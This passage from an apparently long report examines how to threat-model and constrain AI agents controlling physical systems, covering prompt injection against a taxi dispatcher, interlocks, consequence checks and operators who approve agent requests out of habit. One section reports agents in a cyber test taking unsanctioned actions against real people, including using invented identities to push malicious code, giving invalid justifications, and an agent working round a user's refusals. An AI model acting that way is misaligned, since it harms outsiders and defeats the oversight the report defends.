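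Least privilege, the rule that each account gets only the permissions its job needs, matters at least as much. An agent that answers passengers' questions about fares doesn't need access to the stop command, and without that access it can't stop a taxi, whatever message it receives.

Logging needs more detail. Nagaraja and colleagues found no tamper-evident logs at any of the six crossings in the robot design, so after an accident the owner couldn't tell whether the cause was a user's instruction, the model's plan, a false sensor reading or an altered message. The taxi company therefore has to record what the agent read and which model version it used, as well as the command it sent.

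Exposure remains a good guide to risk. An AI dispatcher that accepts requests from anyone on the internet has the same problem as a PLC connected to a cellular modem. For an agent, though, exposure also includes everything it reads. If a company put the dispatcher behind a firewall but let 500 passengers send it messages, the dispatcher would still be exposed to whatever they wrote.

### A valid login no longer shows a valid reason

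The fleet server accepts a stop command if it comes from an authorised account. Authorisation never proved that there was a good reason for the command, because an operator could be dishonest or lose a password. But when operators were human, an attacker had to bribe one or steal credentials to send a command.

An attacker can influence an agent's decision without taking over the account. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a case that the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. A compiler on a shared computer had permission to write usage statistics in a protected directory, which also held the billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

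The agent that dispatches taxis is in the same position as the compiler. A passenger has no right to stop someone else's taxi, but the agent does, so a passenger whose message gets the agent to stop one is using the agent's authority. The stop command then passes every check between the server and the brakes because the agent is authorized to send it.

Hardy's remedy was to attach permissions to each request, so that the compiler would open the debugging file with the user's own rights. The taxi company can partly copy this. While the agent handles a passenger's message, the server could limit it to commands that the passenger may give, such as stopping the taxi they are in. But when the agent bases one decision on a passenger's message, a police notice and a camera image, the server cannot reliably tell whose request the stop command carries out.

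### A flaw without a patch

When a manufacturer fixes a memory error in a car's Bluetooth software, attacks that depend on that error stop working. The owner can check the version number and close the entry in the threat model. A patch like this doesn't eliminate prompt injection, which comes from how language models handle their input. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse", the system's failure to separate instructions from the content it is meant to process.

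Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text to the database separately. Language models have no equivalent separation, so retraining and filters can make attacks rarer but can't rule them out.

The company can fully close some attack routes. If the agent never reads passengers' messages, nobody can attack it through them, but it also can't help a passenger who writes that there is smoke in the taxi. For the routes that stay open, the company can use the procedure that ISO/SAE 21434 already has for retained risks. Some entries will then never be marked "fixed", which accurately reflects the problem.

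### Success as a rate

The attack-potential method gives points for effort and has no factor for how often an attack works. Analysts can convert one into the other. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the attacker needs on average

$$\frac{1}{p}$$

attempts. Suppose a passenger can send one message a minute. If one message in 100 works, the attack takes 100 minutes on average. If one in 10,000 works, it takes 10,000 minutes, or about seven days.

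That extra time adds only one point to the attack's total. Suppose the attacker is proficient (3 points) and needs restricted knowledge of how the dispatcher works (3 points). The total is 6 in the first case and 7 in the second, and both are rated as high feasibility. With a major impact, the risk value is 4 either way, the same as for a stolen operator account. Making the attack 100 times less likely to succeed therefore hardly affects the rating, as long as the attacker can keep trying. Blocking a sender after five suspicious messages would lower the rating far more.

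The rate is also hard to measure because it depends heavily on which wordings the testers try, as Dorzhiev's filter test showed. A clean test result doesn't prove that an attack never works, since one that works 3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

A conventional threat model needs revision when the design changes. The taxi company should also repeat its tests whenever it changes the AI model or its instructions, even if the system diagram stays the same.

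### When the agent exceeds its instructions

In each case so far, an outsider caused the harmful command. An AI agent can also go beyond its instructions when nobody has attacked it. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cyber test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. The institute found that in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions targeting real people and organisations on the internet.

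Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such cases in nine of 43 runs (21%) of Anthropic's own model, Mythos 5. There was one in 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

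The test involved no physical plant, and several of its features made this behaviour more likely. The institute switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and gave the agents internet access. The agents' task was to break into a simulated network, and nobody told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents with the right instructions sometimes behaved the same way. Most of the 19 actions also belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, so they can't be counted as independent events. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent that dispatches taxis would fail.

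A follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), provides more evidence about the cause. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 frequently carried out the attack even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

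According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers repeatedly edited the agent's summary of events to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but the attack rate did not fall. The choice of model mattered much more. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Anthropic restarted the original run from one point and found that Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

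The closest entry in the taxi company's threat model is the dishonest employee, but it only partly fits the agent. Every copy of the agent runs on the same model and may fail in the same circumstances, so the agent is more like a secret key that all the taxis share than a single dishonest operator. The agent can also cause harm without a motive. If the supervisor tells it to keep the airport rank clear, it might stop taxis three streets away, using a valid account and a permitted command to do what it was asked.

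STRIDE can miss an unsafe stop ordered by the agent itself because analysts use it to look for attackers. STPA-Sec handles this case better because analysts ask when a stop would be unsafe, whoever orders it. The company operating the infrastructure should also write down "the agent keeps to its instructions" as an assumption and work out what happens if it is false. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) takes this approach to testing, stating that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

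The results also mean that any reason the agent logs for a stop may not be why it acted. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. A supervisor should therefore compare the agent's commands with the taxis' sensor data instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

### Whether embodied AI fails in a new way

Ma and colleagues argue more broadly that many failures of embodied AI (AI that acts through a robot or vehicle) come from the connection between the model and the physical world. They say that neither research on language models' weaknesses nor traditional machine security fully explains these failures.

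One of their examples is an instruction to grasp a fragile glass quickly. The instruction makes sense, but the movement may need more grip than friction can supply. Suppose two robot fingers each press on a glass of mass $m$ with force $N$, and the coefficient of friction is $\mu$. The greatest upward acceleration before the glass slips is

$$a_{max} = \frac{2 \mu N}{m} - g$$

where $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a 0.4 kg glass and a force of 10 newtons, a dry surface with $\mu = 0.3$ allows 5.2 metres per second squared. A wet one with $\mu = 0.2$ allows only 0.2. The same command to lift at 2 metres per second squared therefore raises the dry glass and drops the wet one, and nothing in the words "pick up the glass" distinguishes the two.

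Ma and colleagues add that a robot can fail even if each part does its job well. A language model chooses a goal, a planner works out a path and a controller drives the motors. Information gets lost at each handoff. For example, the controller receives a path but not the reason part of it should be slow. It can stay within all its limits while carrying out a dangerous goal.

Safety engineers can fairly reply that they have dealt with this problem for years. Leveson built STPA on the idea that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. The taxi that stops on a railway crossing is such a case, because the same stop command would be safe 100 metres earlier. Ma and colleagues' discussion of traditional machine security mainly covers attacks on sensors, control loops, actuators and timing. Because hazard analysis is a separate discipline, their comparison omits it, although it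 offers the best answer to this problem.

Research has shown that industrial robot standards were written for structured workcells, where engineers know the tasks in advance, and only partly cover changing conditions around people. An AI agent's goals can also change while it works. An agent that chooses among ten tools at each of five steps has $10^5$, or 100,000, possible sequences, even before counting the settings for each tool, which is too many for analysts to examine one by one.

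They can instead write rules about dangerous states, such as the taxis' railway-crossing rule. Such a rule applies to all 100,000 plans, but only if the machine can detect the state. A taxi can find a crossing on its map, but a robot may not be able to tell that a glass is wet. The survey by Ma and colleagues doesn't measure what share of failures fits their description. Their argument is most convincing as a warning against approving a plan just because each step looks safe.

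### OWASP's agentic list and MAESTRO

Two newer frameworks were designed for AI agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. This list is separate from OWASP's older list for language model applications, which Nagaraja and colleagues used as their catalogue of conversational threats.

The newer list names several problems with the taxi dispatcher. "Agent goal hijack" covers a passenger's message that changes the agent's goal. "Memory and context poisoning" covers hostile text that stays in its memory. "Human-agent trust exploitation" would include a supervisor who approves whatever the agent proposes. The list also has an entry for "rogue agents", which OWASP published seven months before the unsanctioned actions in the institute's test. An analyst who worked through the list would probably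 have asked what happens if an agent exceeds its instructions.

MAESTRO, which Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2025, divides an agent system into seven layers, including the underlying model, the data it uses, the software that runs the agent, and the other agents it deals with. Analysts look for threats in each layer and then for threats that spread between layers. If the taxi company used several agents, for example one for passengers and one for dispatch, a false message could pass between them, and MAESTRO would help analysts trace its path more than a plain list of risks would.

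Neither framework covers the machine itself in much detail. MAESTRO's seven layers don't include one for physical parts such as brakes or valves, and OWASP's ten entries don't explain when a stop command is dangerous. The taxi company would still need STPA-Sec or something like it to analyze the railway crossing case.

There is also little evidence yet that either framework makes analysts better at finding threats. Experts wrote both from experience, and neither came with a controlled test of how many threats its users find. Case studies have since applied MAESTRO to particular systems, which shows that people can use it but not that it helps them find threats they would otherwise miss. The evidence behind some entries may also be thin, since Xu and colleagues rate research on the risks of interaction between agents as still largely exploratory.

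A proper test could follow the experiments that checked student teams' STRIDE results against an experts' list of threats. Researchers would give several teams the same taxi dispatcher, have some use STRIDE alone and others add one of the new frameworks, and compare which threats each group found and missed. The experts' list would be harder to write than it was for an online newspaper, because they would have to decide which of an agent's possible mistakes count as threats.

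## Defences that limit what any command can do

Analysts will miss some threats to the taxi dispatcher whichever framework they use, so the company also needs defences that work without knowing where a bad command came from. One such defence is an interlock, a mechanism that blocks an unsafe action whatever command arrives. It works equally well against an intruder, a deceived AI agent and an operator who pressed the wrong button.

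Limits close to the actuator are crude but hard to bypass. Placing them further away lets them take more of the situation into account, but makes them depend on software and data that an attacker might change.

### Limits at the machine

The simplest limits are mechanical. If the pump at the water tower delivers at most 150 cubic metres an hour and an overflow pipe can carry away more than that, no command can make the tower spill over its rim. Some water plants feed chemicals from a small tank that staff refill each day, so a runaway dosing pump can add no more than the tank holds. Mechanical limits are suited to preventing actions that are never needed. They are little use for a taxi's brakes, because the taxi must brake fully to avoid a child in the road but must not do so when a lorry is close behind.

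Next comes the independent safety system. Suppose a float switch in the tower cuts the pump's electricity when the water reaches 4.7 metres. It doesn't use the PLC's program or its level reading. If the normal controls fail once in ten years, and the float switch fails one time in 100 when it is needed, the tank overflows on average once in

$$10 \times 100 = 1{,}000 \text{ years}$$

This holds only if the two failures are independent, and an attacker can cause both at once. If the float switch only sends a signal to the PLC, someone who rewrites the PLC's program can make it ignore that signal. Programmable safety controllers have a similar weakness, which is why the Triton attackers targeted one. In their August 2026 warning about Siemens PLCs, NSA, CISA and other agencies say an attack could lead to manipulation of interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey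 of AI that controls machines, recommends testing safeguards both individually and together, because one shared failure can defeat several.

A local-only switch makes some actions impossible from a distance. One such setting blocked a remote motor start in Booz Allen's laboratory. The switch is strongest if it physically interrupts a circuit, because if software only reads its position, whoever controls the software can ignore it. As with a PLC's key switch, staff may leave it in the remote position to avoid driving to the site. The same restriction can protect the defences themselves. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published with partner agencies in January 2026, suggests that owners consider allowing changes to critical security controls only from the site.

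### Rate limits and permitted commands

A rate limit restricts how often a command can arrive or how fast a setting can change. If the taxi company allows five remote stops a minute, an intruder needs 100 minutes to stop all 500 taxis. The limit has to be enforced somewhere the intruder can't change it. A single taxi can't count the commands sent to the others, and an intruder who controls the fleet server could switch off a limit in the server's software. The company could instead keep the secret keys in a separate hardware module that authenticates no more than five stop commands a minute.

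Slow changes also need a fixed bound, because an attacker allowed to raise the tower's 4-metre limit by only one centimetre an hour can still raise it by a metre in just over four days.

A permitted-command list blocks every command that isn't on it. NCSC calls this a "known good" model and recommends checking both the structure of a message and the values inside it. For the tower, the list might contain "start the pump", "stop the pump" and "set the upper limit to between 3 and 4.2 metres". A firewall that parses the industrial protocol can also let an outside office read the water level while blocking every write command it sends.

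The same arrangement can restrict a language model. In *Self-Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM-Based Security Pattern Selection for IoT Systems*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose defences for the gateways that connect small networked devices. A conventional program made the final selection from a catalogue of ten measures and rejected combinations that conflicted or used too much computing power. A deceived agent could still propose a poor measure, but only one from the catalogue. If the catalogue held plant commands instead of security measures, a poor choice from it might be enough to cause harm, because a command such as "start the pump" is normal at a level of 2 metres but bad at 4.9.

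### Checking the predicted consequence

A consequence check takes the machine's state into account. Let $x$ be the estimated state, $u$ the proposed command and $S$ the set of states that the engineers consider safe. The rule is

$$\text{allow } u \text{ only if } f(x,u) \in S$$

Here $f$ is a model that predicts the next state, not the controller's program as in the earlier control loop.

For the tower, suppose the safe set is any level from 1 to 4.5 metres, and the rim is at 5 metres. The floor area (100 square metres) and the flows (150 cubic metres an hour in, 100 out) are the same as before. If an AI agent asks to run the pump for $T$ hours, the predicted level is

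$$f(x,T) = x + \frac{(150 - 100)\,T}{100} = x + 0.5\,T$$

When the water is at 3.8 metres, the check allows a command to pump for one hour, which would raise the level to 4.3 metres, but blocks a command to pump for two hours, which would raise it to 4.8 metres.

Suppose an attacker makes the sensor report a level of 3.2 metres when the water is really at 4.2. The agent asks for two hours of pumping. The check, working as designed, predicts a level of 3.2 + 1 = 4.2 metres and lets the pump start. But two hours of pumping would be enough to raise the real level to 5.2 metres, which is above the rim. Without the float switch, the water would reach the rim after 96 minutes, and 20 cubic metres would spill over in the remaining 24. The switch stops the pump in time because it doesn't use the false reading.

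A safety margin protects against ordinary sensor error. If the reading can be wrong by 0.2 metres, the engineers can refuse any command with a predicted level above 4.3 metres. But the margin doesn't help against an attacker who can report any number. Comparing the reading with other measurements makes this attack harder. A sudden drop from 4.2 to 3.2 metres would mean that 100 cubic metres had left the tank, which the flow meters should have recorded. The attacker would then have to falsify the flow readings too, or change the level reading slowly.

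The prediction can also be wrong even when every reading is correct. If the town's water use falls to 20 cubic metres an hour at night, the hour of pumping that the check allowed raises the water level from 3.8 metres to 5.1 metres.

Another problem is that the rule looks only one step ahead. Suppose the pump takes half an hour to shut down and delivers water at the full rate until it stops. At 4.4 metres the tank is still in the safe set, but the water will reach 4.65 metres whatever anyone does. Engineers therefore need a smaller safe set, in which every state leaves at least one command that keeps the machine inside the set. Control barrier functions, a mathematical method that Huang and colleagues describe in their survey of robots run by language models, keep the machine inside such a set by changing a dangerous command as little as possible instead of rejecting it.

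The other problem arises when the machine is outside the safe set. If the water is at 4.8 metres and opening a drain would lower it to 4.7, the rule blocks the drain command because 4.7 is still too high. Designers need a separate rule for recovery, such as allowing any command that brings the level closer to the safe range.

Researchers have built similar checks for laboratories. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into software that blocks forbidden actions, such as a transfer that would mix hydrochloric acid with bleach. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) describes a filter for an apparatus that traps single charged atoms. An AI agent writes the control scripts and can reach the equipment only through the filter, which simulates each script before releasing it. The filter is limited in checking scripts whose later steps depend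 on a measurement, presumably because the result isn't available when the simulation runs.

Control engineers have worked for decades on filters that limit what commands can do. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, notes that many existing methods need an accurate model of the machine and a verified safe set. Both are easier to get for a water tank than for a robot in a kitchen.

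### TwinGridShield

Electricity grids suit consequence checks well because engineers already have good grid models. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) puts a check between an AI agent and a simulated grid. The agent has no credentials for any switch or generator. It can only propose commands, which a conventional program called the monitor either releases or blocks.

1. The monitor checks that the command is one of four permitted kinds: change a generator's output, open a power line, disconnect some customers' load or do nothing. It also checks the names and numbers in the command.
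2. It applies the command to a model of the grid's current state and calculates the new flow on every line.
3. It releases the command only if the grid stays in one piece, no line or generator exceeds its limits, and the disconnected load stays within a set budget.
4. If any test fails, it does nothing, lists the broken limits, and passes the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

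The flow calculation is a standard simplification known as DC power flow. The flow on a line between points $i$ and $j$ is

$$F_{ij} = b_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)$$

where $b_{ij}$ is a property of the line and $\theta$ is the voltage angle, which measures how far the alternating voltage at one point runs ahead of another. When a line opens, its power moves to the remaining lines. Suppose two identical lines each carry 60 megawatts (MW) and can safely carry 100. Opening one would put 120 MW on the other, so the monitor refuses.

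Rafy tested this on a standard power grid model with 14 buses (junctions where lines, generators and customers connect), five generators and 20 branches. He ran 500 trials with an attack and 500 without. He used a random program in place of a language model agent and set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack. It did so in 421 of the 500 attack trials, but because he had set the rate, this result doesn't measure how easily a real agent would be deceived.

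| Defence | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials |
|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Check of the command's format only | 421 |
| Filter for suspicious text | 210 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 |

The format check stopped none of the unsafe commands because they were all correctly formatted. TwinGridShield also blocked all 40 unsafe commands in the trials without an attack, which represent honest mistakes, and it blocked no safe commands. Its check took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, but the test grid had only 14 buses, far fewer than a real grid.

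Rafy used the same model to label commands as unsafe and to block them, so the zero result confirms only that the program follows its own rule, as he acknowledges. He therefore ran a second test in which the real grid differed from the model. When the load at each bus could be up to 20% higher or lower than measured, 5.63% of the unsafe commands got through. When every line's true limit was 20% below the limit in the model, 30.09% got through.

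The two-line example explains the larger figure. If each line carries 45 MW, opening one puts 90 MW on the other. The monitor allows this because its model gives the remaining line a limit of 100 MW, but if that line can really carry only 80 MW, it is now overloaded. Errors in the loads partly cancel out, whereas overstated limits all make the monitor too permissive. Rafy suggests safety margins, which would have prevented this overload but would also block some safe commands.

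He also proves that no released command takes the grid outside the safe set, assuming that every command passes through the monitor, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the model exactly predicts everything the safety limits cover. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, so the proof's practical value is in showing what an owner has to protect. An attacker who changes the line limits, falsifies the grid measurements or finds another route to a switch defeats the check without tampering with the agent.

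The study leaves out voltage limits, rapid disturbances, failures that spread from line to line, outdated information about which lines are connected, and harmful sequences of commands. The monitor also does not check whether a command serves a legitimate purpose, so an attacker could still have the agent disconnect customers as long as the total stayed within the budget.

### Human approval

When TwinGridShield rejects a command, a person may have to decide what to do. Many companies would have a person approve everything an AI agent does, which works only if that person has enough time and attention.

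The time an operator has to intervene depends on the process. An operator has two hours to stop the tower from overflowing but only seconds to stop a taxi before it reaches a railway crossing. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The number of requests matters too. If an agent proposes 120 commands an hour and each takes one minute to check, the work comes to

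$$120 \times 1 = 120 \text{ minutes of checking per hour}$$

which would take two people with nothing else to do. A lone operator has to delay the agent or check less carefully.

Evidence from software development suggests that people often don't check commands carefully before approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had a research company replace one request with an obviously dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

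Anthropic was justifying a decision to replace manual approval with that reviewer, and the testers had less reason to care because they weren't working on their own projects. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline within sessions, since the stakes were low throughout.

Human reviewers did better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who approved each action separately let through 40.3% of the overreaching actions. With an automated reviewer, about 46% got through. A third group wrote standing rules beforehand, which cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but they let through about 60%. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask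 me", then said yes when asked. The overreaching actions weren't necessarily dangerous, so some people may not have minded them.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code from AI agents approved more of it over time while writing 28% fewer comments. They may have done so out of habit or because they had learned that the code was good. Habit fits the data better, because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

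None of these people were running a plant. Control room operators have more training and more at stake, and they may receive fewer requests, so the percentages probably don't apply to them. Still, it would be unwise to assume that operators are immune.

Approval requests may work better if they show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. An operator could judge "the tank will reach 4.8 metres by 3 o'clock" much more easily than a line of code, and a consequence check already calculates that level. People may also pay more attention to bigger decisions, since Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of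 its individual requests.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to send people fewer approval requests. Fixed rules block dangerous actions, other rules allow harmless ones, and a person reviews only the rest. A refusal should also stop the agent from reaching the same result another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, then saw the agent continue with a different approach and could not tell whether it still respected those refusals.

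### The remote stop

The company needs a command to stop the taxis if the AI dispatcher or the taxis' driving software fails. An intruder could use the same command to block a city's streets. Authentication would prevent outsiders from sending it, as it would have done on Poland's railways, but would not stop someone who has taken over an authorised account or the fleet server.

The company has three ways to reduce this risk. With local fallback, each taxi monitors itself and pulls over when it detects a fault, without waiting for a command. With two-person release, one operator can stop one taxi, but a second person must approve any command to the whole fleet. With staged stopping, the taxis pull over a few at a time, so staff can cancel a false command before it reaches all of them.

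Waiting has a cost if the danger is real. Suppose the fault causes one collision per 1,000 hours of driving. With 500 taxis and an average wait of $w$ hours before a taxi stops, the expected number of collisions is

$$\frac{500\,w}{1{,}000}$$

In the table, staff notice and cancel a false command after ten minutes, and the second person takes five minutes to approve a genuine one. These times are invented, as is the collision rate.

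| Design | Taxis an intruder with one operator account stops | Expected collisions during a genuine fault |
|---|---|---|
| One person stops the whole fleet at once | 500 | About 0 |
| Two-person release | 0 | 0.04 |
| Staged, 20 taxis a minute | 200 | 0.10 |
| Staged, five taxis a minute | 50 | 0.42 |

On these numbers, two-person release is clearly better than slow staging. But it fails if the intruder controls the server that checks for the second approval, or if nobody else is on duty at night. If the intruder does control that server, staging can still limit the damage as long as separate hardware enforces it. A company could combine the two by starting each stop slowly and letting a second person speed it up.

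Local fallback avoids most of this trade-off because it needs no message from outside. But it can't completely replace the remote stop, because a taxi can detect a failed camera more easily than it can tell that a dispatcher is sending it to the wrong street. If a lost connection triggers the fallback, the fleet is also still vulnerable to jamming, as in the attack tree. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software system for robots, monitors a regular "heartbeat" signal to detect failed communication. If a taxi loses such a signal but can still drive safely by itself, it should finish its trip or find a parking space.

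A safe stop differs from machine to machine. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which can put the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach. Even after stopping safely, the robot may not be able to resume its task. A chemical reactor may need its cooling pump to keep running, so a command that halts everything could be dangerous.

For a plant, the closest equivalent to the fleet stop is cutting its connections to the outside. NCSC recommends planning and testing this in advance. A plant with well-separated connections can cut off a single compromised contractor and keep the rest, but one with few internal barriers may have to disconnect everything. If one-way hardware carries the plant's readings out, that link can stay open while staff close the others. The process inside has to be able to run without outside connections, because otherwise isolating the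 plant would shut it down.

### What governments recommend

CISA and its partners' December 2025 guidance on AI in OT starts from the principle that people remain responsible for safety. Besides limiting AI's active control without a person involved, it recommends that owners:

- provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation, and decide beforehand how poor the AI's results must be before they switch
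- send data out of the plant to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection inwards
- give the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of staff and other machines
- test it away from the working plant first, and include its possible failures in emergency plans

It also tells owners to ask suppliers for control over when built-in AI features are on. That matters because a plant might acquire an AI system just by replacing an old device.

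The January 2026 guidance covers connections to OT in general. It recommends that owners justify each connection, open it only when needed, and have equipment inside the plant initiate it, so that no inbound port stays exposed to the internet. Systems used only for monitoring or analysis should not be able to send control commands, which applies least privilege to AI models that only make forecasts. Owners should also check that they can operate manually if a connection fails.

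Neither document is binding. CISA describes all action under its document as voluntary, and NCSC calls its principles goals rather than minimum requirements. Small utilities have few technical staff and would struggle to meet many of the principles.

Almost all the public evidence of uptake is of organisations passing the January document on. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology* (2026) told American water utilities about it in mid-January. Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, promotes it to customers, and the August warning about Siemens PLCs lists it as a resource. None of this shows that any plant has changed anything. The July attacks on exposed American water systems came six months after the guidance appeared.
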